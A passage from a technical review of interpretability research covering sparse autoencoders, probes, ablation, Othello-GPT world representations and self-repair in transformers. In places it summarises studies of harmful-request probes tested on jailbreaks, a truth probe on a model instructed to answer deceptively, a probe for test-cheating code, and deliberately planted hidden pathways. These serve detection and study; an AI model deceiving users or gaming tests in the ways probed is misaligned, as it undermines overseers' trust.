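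But sharing across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations don't explain most of the instability that Paulo and Belrose found. Delisle and Tan cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues that may explain more of it. In that work, individual latents often failed to recur between runs, but the subspaces they span together mostly did recur.

### Attribution graphs that turn on small differences

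Researchers also use latents as the parts of circuits. They use attribution graphs to predict how changing a latent at one layer would change the latents at the next. They calculate this from slopes measured before the change and assume that the same latents stay active.

Attribution graphs assume that the same latents stay active after an ablation. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, shows how often that assumption fails in TopK SAEs. For example, an SAE might keep only the two highest-scoring latents when the top three score 5, 3 and 2.9. If an ablation at the previous layer lowers the second score to 2.8, the third latent replaces the second. The third latent's activation rises from 0 to 2.9, and the second's falls from 3 to 0. The graph would have predicted only that the second latent's activation falls from 3 to 2.8.

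In five public pairs of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), ablating one latent changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Li's correction adds the predicted changes to all the latents' scores and selects the top latents again. On one pair from the small model Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error from 0.74 to 0.12, where 1 is the error from predicting no change.

But Li's corrected values predicted changes in the model's output on a grammar task less accurately than the uncorrected ones. The jumps did occur in the dictionary, but latents that entered or left the selection implied a bigger change in the activation than the model actually made, much as the swap in the example overstates a change of 0.2. Graphs built from two seeds can differ for the same reason. When Li transferred a graph from one seed to another, much of what was lost involved latents just below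 the cutoff.

### Dictionaries and probes on practical tasks

When the true dictionary is unknown, researchers can still test whether an SAE helps with a task they can score. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines or the mood of a tweet. They compared probes trained on a few SAE latents with ordinary probes trained on the full activations. They hoped the SAE probes would do better when good data were scarce, because a dictionary of meaningful concepts should leave a probe less to learn.

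To simulate choosing a tool in practice, the team picked the method that did best on validation data for each task, then scored it on new data. With ample training data, an SAE probe was picked on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average performance. Adding them didn't meaningfully improve performance when examples were few or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, ordinary logistic regression did better on average than SAE probes when some labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts. The researchers write in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they found a strong enough baseline.

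Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in March 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, then tested them on datasets and jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a model's safeguards) that the probes had not seen. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. A probe on one SAE latent could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it but did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the unfamiliar requests. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

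A linear probe also did worse when the team trained it on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. This suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information, so choosing better latents would not have been enough. Smith and colleagues leave two explanations open. The model may represent harmful intent as a mixture of many concepts, which the probe combines and the SAE correctly keeps apart, or it may have a single concept that the SAE failed to learn.

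The results don't show that a probe's direction is closer to the model's own units. A probe has the advantage of being trained on labels for the task, which SAE training doesn't use. SAEs may still help when nobody knows what to look for. Smith and colleagues used them to find formatting differences between their harmful and harmless examples that a probe could have used, although they thought simpler methods might have found these too. The team then reduced its work on SAEs. By December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a wider move away from reverse-engineering whole networks and toward methods judged by their performance on measurable tasks.

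### Neurons instead of dictionaries

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers may not need a dictionary. SAEs became popular because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents those concepts as overlapping directions. Cammarata, who helped develop the early evidence for this idea, now thinks the field misread that evidence.

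The essay's main example is InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural features, and judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron) had one main function. Another 7% or so had two related functions, and Cammarata could not yet explain 2% to 4%.

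On this account, many of a neuron's seemingly unrelated responses developed from a single earlier one. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it had stored two unrelated things.

Leask and colleagues, by contrast, give the standard view that neurons proved inadequate as units because one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. Audits in 2023 supported that view. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The jump from 1.7% to 90% doesn't show how much networks have changed, because the tools and the standards for saying a neuron has "one job" changed too. Cammarata accepts that the exact figure depends on the auditor's thresholds. The InceptionV1 comparison is more convincing because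 it kept the model's size and data fixed.

An older post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which the debate often conflates. A neuron can have several meanings without superposition, for instance if the network stores concepts along perpendicular directions that don't line up with its neurons. This supports Cammarata's complaint that mixed neurons were weak evidence for superposition. But neurons with one main function don't prove that every concept has its own neuron. A high rate of interpretable neurons also needs to be compared with the rate in an untrained network, since SAE latents from random networks also received good descriptions.

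The two camps also often study different parts of a model. Cammarata examines neurons inside a network's layers, while Leask, Chanin and their colleagues trained SAEs on a transformer's residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. The residual stream has no neurons of its own, so legible neurons would not be enough to describe it.

One clear advantage of neurons is that everyone who studies a given model starts from the same list of them. Researchers can still disagree about what each neuron means. An automated tool described one neuron in Cammarata's audit as responding to the *Titanic* and to several unrelated things. The tool used only the words before each response, so it did not account for the next word, which was "boat" in many of the "unrelated" cases.

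## A truth probe and the latents that change the model's answer

A probe gives one direction in a network's activations, and an SAE gives thousands. Researchers can apply both to the same layer, remove the latents that align with the probe's direction, and see whether the model's behavior changes. If it doesn't, the results seem to conflict, because the probe found information that the model apparently doesn't need.

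### Readable information and used information

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this distinction on BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained linear probes to predict grammatical properties of words from BERT's final activations. To remove a property, they deleted the directions that a probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered activations. From the unaltered activations, it got 94% of words right.

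| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Words right after removal | Words right after removing equally many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92% | 32% | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name | 94% | 86% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 59% | 94% | 94% |

Probes could easily detect phrase boundaries in BERT, but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but no longer rely on them by the last one.

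The result also depends on the task. In this test, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at 58%, and removing phrase boundaries lowered it by about 1 percentage point. Removing grammatical dependencies took out 738 directions and left BERT with 7% of words right, but removing 738 random directions left it with only 12%, so most of that damage is not evidence about grammar.

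### Two rankings of the same latents

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied the question at the level of individual latents. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a chat model from Google, factual statements on topics such as cities and inventors, and told it to answer deceptively with True or False. They then fitted a probe, a direction that separates true statements from false ones, to the layer-20 activations just before the answer. A random true statement scored higher on the probe than a random false one 98% of the time. The model's answer was correct only 40% of the time under this instruction, so the probe tracks whether the statement is true rather than what the model will answer.

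The researchers then ranked the 16,384 latents of a public SAE in two ways. Let w be the probe's direction, dᵢ the direction of latent i, and fᵢ how strongly that latent is active. The first ranking measures alignment with the probe:

|cᵢ| = |w · dᵢ|

The second measures how sensitive the model's answer is to the latent:

Aᵢ = E[|∂M/∂fᵢ|], where M = logit(True) − logit(False)

A logit is the raw score behind a token's probability, so M is the score for "True" minus the score for "False". Aᵢ is the average rate at which M changes as latent i becomes stronger.

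The two top-16 lists shared 2 latents, and the top-200 lists shared 22. The overlap stayed around 12% at every list length Tiwari and colleagues report, and the rank correlation was 0.10. By chance, the lists would share only 0.02 latents in the top 16 and 2.4 in the top 200, so the rankings are related, but most of each list is missing from the other.

### Removing the latents

To ablate a set of latents, the researchers subtracted fᵢdᵢ for each one from the activation, let the model continue, and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 54 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 27% of answers. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random latents flipped 1%. Removing only 16 shared latents flipped about 13%, roughly twice the rate for the 16 latents best aligned with the probe. The rate peaked at 31% with 96 shared latents and fell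 to 10% with 126, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way.

Tiwari and colleagues ran several controls. Every answer remained a valid "True" or "False", so the ablations had not just broken the model. Over five seeds with resampled data, ablating the shared, probe-only and random sets flipped an average of 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0% of answers. When the researchers ranked the latents on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the figures were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%. The order stayed the same, but the gap between the shared and probe-only sets narrowed. The random sets are a weak baseline, because most latents are inactive on any one input and removing them changes little.

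Removing 16 shared latents pushed the model's answers toward False rather than making it more honest. On 800 statements, the removal changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Part of this imbalance arose because the model had originally answered True to 710 of the 800 statements. Even so, 12% of its True answers flipped, compared with only 4% of its False ones. The push toward False made the model obey the instruction to deceive when a statement was true and answer correctly when it was false.

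### What the conflict consists of

Alignment and the gradient disagree partly because alignment measures how the probe's reading would change if a latent became stronger, while the gradient measures how the model's answer would change.

Another part of the disagreement is an artifact of leaving out fᵢ. Suppose one latent has an alignment of 3 but is inactive on a given statement, while another has an alignment of 1 and a strength of 5. The first ranks higher, even though it contributes nothing to the probe's reading and the second contributes 5. The rankings of the inputs to 2a + b differed for the same reason.

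Tiwari and colleagues took strength into account by training a mask to reproduce the probe's reading from the actual contributions of as few latents as possible. Only 3 of the mask's top 16 latents were also among the 16 best aligned ones. The table compares sets of 16 latents, averaged over five seeds, and its last column shows the relative change in the probe's reading.

| Latents removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's reading |
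|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The mask used no information about the model's answer, yet its latents flipped more answers than the shared ones. They flipped about as many answers as removing the probe's whole direction, which flipped 18.1%. So the model's answer does depend on the direction the probe found, and the paper's title overstates its results. Choosing latents by alignment alone failed, and so did choosing them by gradient alone, which also ignores how active a latent is.

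This artifact doesn't explain everything. Ablating the shared latents flipped twice as many answers as ablating the best aligned ones, even though it moved the probe's reading less than a third as far and removed less of the activation (5.7% of its length, against 13.9%). An ablation removes a latent's entire direction, including the parts that the probe ignores, so the shared latents probably affect the answer largely through those parts. Two ablations can have similar flip rates and still flip different answers, or flip them for different reasons. The flip rates of 12.1% for the shared latents and 18.1% for the probe's direction therefore don't establish Tiwari and colleagues' claim that the shared latents carry two-thirds of the direction's effect.

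It can even be unclear which latents a probe relies on. The researchers left out a second truth probe, a logistic regression, because its most heavily weighted latents depended on how strongly training penalized large weights. Its training accuracy was at least 98% at every setting. But when its top 30 latents without the penalty were compared with its top 30 under the strongest penalty, only 7% of the latents on either list were on both.

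The method also needs an SAE that preserves what the probe detects. The team tried the method on a Qwen3-8B probe that recognizes code written to cheat on tests, but the SAE's reconstruction kept only 26% of the probe's signal. Ablating latents changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction but almost none on the original activations.

### What ordinary prompts can't reveal

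Researchers calculate many scores, including alignment with a probe, by observing a model as it processes ordinary prompts. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such scores do not in general determine what an intervention will do.

For example, suppose two prompts have activations (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the model's outputs are 1 and 2. The functions x₁ and x₁ + 5x₂ both fit. Any score based on those two prompts is the same for both functions, because the second coordinate doesn't vary. But adding 1 to that coordinate changes the output by 0 under the first function and by 5 under the second. More prompts help only if their activations vary in the direction of the intervention. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, each group had at most eleven prompts, so its activations could vary in at most ten independent directions,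 and nearly all of a typical intervention lay outside the space spanned by those directions.

Someone with access to the model can calculate the gradient instead. If Δ is the change that an intervention makes to an activation and ∇F is the gradient of the output, the estimated effect is

α = E[Δ · ∇F]

A linear probe gives a rival estimate, ρ, which is its fitted slope times the average change. Guo and colleagues show that the gap between the two splits exactly into three terms:

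ρ − α = s + c − e

The first, s, appears when the slope fitted across prompts differs from the model's average local slope. The second, c, appears when the probed quantity normally varies with other quantities that the intervention doesn't change. The third, e, is the covariance between the size of the change and the model's sensitivity to it. The paper gives a small example of each. The last column shows the true average effect, which follows directly from the function.

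| Output | Activations | Intervention | Probe (ρ) | Gradient (α) | Source of the gap | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | −1 or 1 | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | s = −2 | 4 |
| x₂ | x₁ and x₂ always equal | Add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | c = 1 | 0 |
| x²/4 | 0 or 2 | Set x to 0 | −½ | −1 | e = −½ | −½ |

In the third row, the probe is right and the gradient is off by a factor of two. The gradient predicts the effect of small changes, and an ablation can be a large change.

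On real models, the gradient did much better than the probe. Guo and colleagues ablated single latents in GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as naming a country's language. When an ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in only 17–35%. The probe could score below the 50% expected from random guessing because it read only the last position in the prompt. It predicted no change for latents that were inactive there, and the researchers counted each such prediction as a miss. Probes that averaged over all positions mostly avoided this problem, but they still disagreed with the gradient about the direction for 16–54% of latents and typically overestimated the size of the effect.

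These results are compatible with the weak performance of the gradient ranking on the truth task, because Guo and colleagues multiply the gradient by the change that the ablation makes, which depends on how active the latent is. When they steered the model by adding a latent's direction, their estimate remained accurate for most latents up to the highest strength the latent had reached on the prompts. At five times that strength, the estimate was off by more than half its own value for most latents.

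### Latents for uncertainty and for error

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, used ablation to test whether the same latents are involved in a model's uncertainty and its mistakes. They sorted multiple-choice questions by whether the model was right and whether it was confident, leaving out the half with middling confidence. Uncertainty latents were more active when the model was uncertain but right than when it was confident and right. Incorrectness latents were more active when it was confident but wrong. Some latents met both conditions.

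In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a single uncertainty latent lowered accuracy by up to 10 points, while removing a single incorrectness latent changed it by an average of 0.03 points. Removing 55 of the mixed latents together raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut the model's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of its answer probabilities, by 75%. Gemma-2-9B showed the same pattern, with a smaller accuracy gain of 0.2 points. Patel and colleagues call the uncertainty latents essential, the incorrectness latents inert and the mixed latents detrimental.

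A classifier trained on the incorrectness latents predicted mistakes hardly better than chance, so the latents held little information, although they look like another case of information that a model holds but doesn't use. The team tested thousands of latents at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests, the same omission that produced apparent brain activity in the dead salmon. When the researchers split the questions at the median confidence instead, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness latents stayed in that group. Other parts of the network can also compensate for a missing latent, so an ablation without effect doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the latent.

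The label "detrimental" also needs care. The 55 mixed latents had passed a screen that kept only those whose removal reduced uncertainty without lowering accuracy. When the researchers screened for reduced uncertainty alone, removing the selected latents lowered accuracy by 10.8 points. The model that gained 1.1 points still answered 37% of questions wrong, and it was much more confident in its answers.

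### States the network never enters on its own

An ablation can also mislead if the altered activation is unlike any that the network produces on its own. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Enough swaps of this kind will produce points outside almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. The researchers also found such departures in language models, even when they only replaced activations with an SAE's reconstructions.

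Leaving the natural range is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but harmful if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use, because the answer may then change as predicted for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim. The pathway matters to anyone claiming to have found how the model normally produces its answers, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to control them.

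*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested this danger by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions had depended on them. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than interventions that worked properly. A small change is therefore not necessarily a natural one, so it is less reassuring that removing the shared truth latents took away only 5.7% of the activation's length.

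To look for the problem in unmodified models, Liu and Chen forced later neurons to stay within their normal range and measured how much of the effect disappeared. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside that range. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B for directions that change the answer, which excluded the most obvious ones. On a grammar task, about 30% of its successes relied on such neurons. But when the planted pathways used unusual combinations of individually normal values, the check caught at most 2.6% of the cases.

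Liu and Chen studied patching and learned directions, not the ablation of SAE latents, so it is still unclear whether the objection applies to the truth study. Zero is a normal value for any one latent, but switching off 16 active latents at once may produce a combination that never occurs naturally. The same check would be a useful start. Gemma answered False to 90 of the 800 statements without any intervention, so researchers could keep later neurons within the range seen in those runs and count how many of the 86 flips to False remain.

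## Linear and nonlinear probes of a model that plays Othello

The truth probe was linear, so it could only multiply the numbers in an activation by fixed weights and add up the results. A probe with a hidden layer can detect more, but it can also compute more of the answer itself. In 2022 and 2023, this difference led to conflicting accounts of a small transformer that plays the board game Othello.

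### The model and its first probes

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's color, and the trapped discs then change color. A disc can change color many times, so a list of who placed each disc does not show each disc's current color.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played, not the rules or the state of the board. The model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. A version trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of 0.02%, so memorized games can't explain this accuracy.

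To test whether the model represents the state of the board, the researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. They also probed an untrained copy and a version trained on about 112,000 championship games. The table gives the lowest error rate across layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
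| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

About 53% of the squares held a disc. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the color of each disc at random would be wrong on about 26.5% of squares, almost the same error rate as the linear probe on the untrained network. The best linear probe's error rate was about six percentage points lower, so it had learned something about color. But if it identified every empty square, it got the color of more than a third of the discs wrong.

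Li and colleagues then used the nonlinear probe to edit the model's activations. At each layer from the fourth onward, they adjusted the activation by gradient descent until the probe classified a chosen disc as the other color. They compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the model's top N predictions, counting both wrong and missing moves. The model averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game could reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The edits made the model's predictions fit the new board, even when the board was unlike any in training.

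### Did the model or the probe compute the colors?

Li and colleagues concluded that the model encodes the board nonlinearly, meaning that no single direction in the activations separates black from white on a given square. This would have been a problem for methods such as sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as sums of directions.

The other possibility was that the model encodes something simpler and the nonlinear probe computes the colors from it. Nanda pointed out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that, in an extreme case, a powerful enough probe could extract the list of moves and work out the whole board by itself.

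The nonlinear probe is unlikely to have done the whole calculation itself, because it did hardly better than the linear probe on the untrained network, whose activations also carry information about the moves. The edits were further evidence that the probe had found something the model uses. But neither result ruled out that the probe did one last step of the calculation. Nanda reports that researchers disagreed about this in advance. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, predicted that the probe was computing the colors from a linear encoding, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's coauthors, expected a truly nonlinear one.

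### A label that changes sign every turn

Nanda noticed that some neurons were active only on every other move. One of them responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when black was about to move, and to the opposite colors when white was about to move. In both cases, the opponent has D1 and the player about to move has E2. The model predicts moves for both players, and the same rules apply to both, so one version of each rule is enough.

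A single square shows why this makes a linear probe for color fail. Suppose the activation contains a number m, which is +1 if the disc on that square belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Suppose it also contains a number p, which is +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is.

| Player about to move | Disc | m | p | Color (black = +1, white = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
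| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Black | White | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| White | White | +1 | −1 | −1 |

A linear probe calculates am + bp + k and outputs "black" if the total is positive. Getting both black cases right requires a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0, and adding these gives k > 0. Getting both white cases right requires −a + b + k < 0 and a − b + k < 0, which gives k < 0. Since k can't be both positive and negative, the probe must get at least one of the four cases wrong, even though the activation contains everything needed to work out the color.

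A nonlinear probe can calculate the color, m × p, because it here equals |m + p| − 1, which requires only a hidden layer with two units. Nanda suspected that the original probe had learned to do something similar. A probe that only has to identify whose disc it is needs only m.

As a check, Nanda trained a linear probe only on positions where black was about to move. In those rows of the table, color and m are the same. The probe was almost perfect on these positions and, with its answers reversed, worked reasonably well when white was about to move.

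Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then compared the two kinds of label systematically. These are the best results at any layer:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The new labels also made editing simpler. To change the owner of a disc, the researchers added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activation at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the 0.12 from gradient descent. To remove a disc, they added the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 from gradient descent.

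### What the conflict revealed

The linear probes' results for color and ownership were both correct, but they measured different things. One measured how well a weighted sum of the activation can predict a disc's color, and the other measured how well it can predict the disc's owner. The disagreement between linear and nonlinear probes for color was useful because it suggested that the color was available only through a further calculation. Changing the labels from color to owner then showed that the model encodes ownership instead. Each of the earlier explanations was therefore partly right, since the model did compute the state of the board, but the nonlinear probe computed the colors.

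For anyone who knows whose turn it is, "black or white" and "mine or yours" describe the same board. Only "mine or yours" matches the model's encoding, but Li and colleagues had chosen "black or white" because people usually describe the game that way. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

Other evidence supports the new labels, which matters because one set may work by luck if researchers try enough of them. Nanda had found the alternating neurons before training the new probes, the edits worked, and some of the model's attention heads (the parts that bring in information from earlier moves) attend only to one player's moves, switching between odd and even positions each turn.

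The result also illustrates that an encoding is linear or nonlinear only with respect to a chosen quantity. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron in a physics model whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron encodes distance nonlinearly, but it linearly encodes squared distance, the quantity that appears in Newton's law of gravity.

Garg (2026) later measured how much a probe could learn without tracking any flips, in *How High Is 0.6?*. A classifier given who had placed each disc, and when, predicted the color of squares with 80% accuracy. The linear color probe reached 74%, so its score was no evidence that the model keeps track of the board. When the labels were "mine or yours" instead of color, the same kind of classifier reached 81% and the linear probe 99%, and most of that gap must come from information about flips.

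### How the model works out the board

A simple program would update the board after every move, but a transformer with eight layers can't do this for a game of up to 60 moves. Each update depends on the finished board from the previous move, so the model would run out of layers.

Research from 2024 suggested that the model instead combines many local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rule, which a single early neuron carries out. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the encoding of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs", from the point of view of the next player. This is often right, because the move may have flipped those discs. But the rule is wrong if B4, C4 and D4 all belong to the next player and the square beyond them is empty, because nothing in that line flips. Other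 rules must then correct the error.

Singh and colleagues looked for more of these rules automatically. They tried to predict each neuron's activation with a decision tree, using at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

They then tested whether the model uses these neurons. For each square, they chose one pattern of discs that makes a move there legal and ablated the neurons whose rules matched it. Away from the center of the board, this cut the move's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, the ablation had this effect in only 8% of cases. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules predict, but the move usually kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other mechanisms must contribute. Singh and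 colleagues mention one candidate from Maar's student project, *exploring how othellogpt computes its world model*, which studies how flips change the ownership of discs across the board.

The model may sometimes predict legal moves without using the whole board. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right with the earliest layer at which the model's predicted moves were all legal. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common toward the end of the game. By then few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a shortcut could work well. Yet editing the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these late positions, leaving 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. The model therefore seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

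### Does this amount to a model of the board?

Many researchers think that language models trained on Othello learn to represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models and reported recovering the board with up to 99% accuracy, which they considered much stronger evidence than the original experiments. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as a compelling example of a model that keeps track of a changing world.

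In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) are more skeptical. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained Othello models further on small samples of these labels. A model that organizes games by their boards should give the same answer for two move sequences that lead to the same board, and often different answers for different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 on the same-board test and 0.62 on the different-board test. An identical transformer without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning Othello had not improved either score.

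In another test, Vafa and colleagues trained a model to output the board directly. Even when its board had some squares wrong, it often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. They conclude that such models often recover only "enough of" the board to find those moves.

This is compatible with the successful edits, which show how a trained model predicts the next move, not how it learns a new task. Part of the difference may also come from which layers are used. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) found in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* that edits to a single layer worked best about halfway through the network and failed in later layers, where the model turns the board into legal moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) had also found that the board influences predictions from about the middle layers. Less information about the board might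 therefore be available for a new task that relies on the final layers.

Brodjian and colleagues also trained the same transformer on simpler versions of the game. In two of them, a player could place a disc next to any of their own discs without trapping anything. The probe score in the table is the share of errors that a linear probe avoids compared with always guessing each square's most common state. The edit score is 1 if the model's predictions match the edited board and −1 if they match the original one.

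| Rules | Probe score | Edit score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Simpler placement, with flips | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Simpler placement, no flips | 0.99 | −0.23 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.00 | −0.95 |

The probe did best on the game where editing failed most completely. Under those rules, every game fills in the same checkerboard, so a disc's color depends only on its square. A probe can therefore recover the board perfectly even from an untrained network, and the model doesn't need to represent color separately from position. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that more complex rules leave fewer shortcuts that predict equally well, making the model more likely to encode the actual board.

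The training games matter too. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work by Vafa and colleagues, who found that the model trained on championship games could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another, even when both openings led to the same board. The model trained on random games did not have this problem.

Even that model becomes less reliable late in the game. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58. Nanda and colleagues found that their board probes also became less accurate in late positions, but they could not tell whether the model computes the board less accurately because shortcuts are good enough, or learned the shortcuts because the board is hard for it to compute.

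## Ablation and direct contribution in networks that compensate for damage

Othello-GPT seems to use both the board and shortcuts to choose its moves. A network with more than one route to an answer may still give that answer after a researcher removes one route, which makes it harder to say how important any single part is. Ablation and direct contribution, two common measures of importance, often give very different numbers for the same part.

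### Two measures and two kinds of compensation

A transformer's last step turns the running total of its parts' outputs into a logit for every possible next token. Because the outputs are added together, a researcher can measure one part's direct contribution to a chosen token's logit by putting that part's output through the last step alone. The part's ablation effect is how far the same logit falls when the researcher removes the part and runs the rest of the network.

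Suppose part A adds 2 to the logit of the right answer. When A is missing, a later part, B, makes up 1.5, so the logit falls by only 0.5. A's direct contribution is 2 and its ablation effect is 0.5, and both numbers are correct. Researchers call the missing 1.5 compensation, or self-repair. It can arise in two ways:

| Kind of compensation | B's contribution with A present | B's contribution with A removed | A and B together, before and after |
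|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 1.5 | 2, then 1.5 |
| Erasure | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5, then 0 |

In the first case, B takes over A's function. In the second, B normally cancels most of what A adds and stops when there is nothing left to cancel. The two measures of A are the same in both, so a researcher has to look at B's contribution in each run to tell the cases apart.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the model should complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A few attention heads, which the researchers called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads, they came across backup: other heads that normally did little copying took over the copying. Two more heads opposed the name movers by lowering the logit of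 the right name.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for compensation throughout a larger language model from the Chinchilla family, with 32 layers and 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts, using 15 replacements, and measured how far the logit fell.

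For most prompts and layers, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct contribution. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of information. The early layers, by contrast, contributed almost nothing directly, but removing them did a lot of damage because later layers build on their output. The two measures correlated poorly outside the late layers.

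To find the cause, McGrath and colleagues recalculated every later layer's direct contribution after each ablation. When they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, for example, the heads in layer 20 contributed more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several feedforward layers that had been lowering the top answer's logit now lowered it less. The model therefore showed both backup and erasure. Together, these restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. At layer 23, a linear fit between the layer's direct contribution and the compensation for its loss explained 92% of the variation between prompts.

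Wang and colleagues suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause.

### How much comes from normalization

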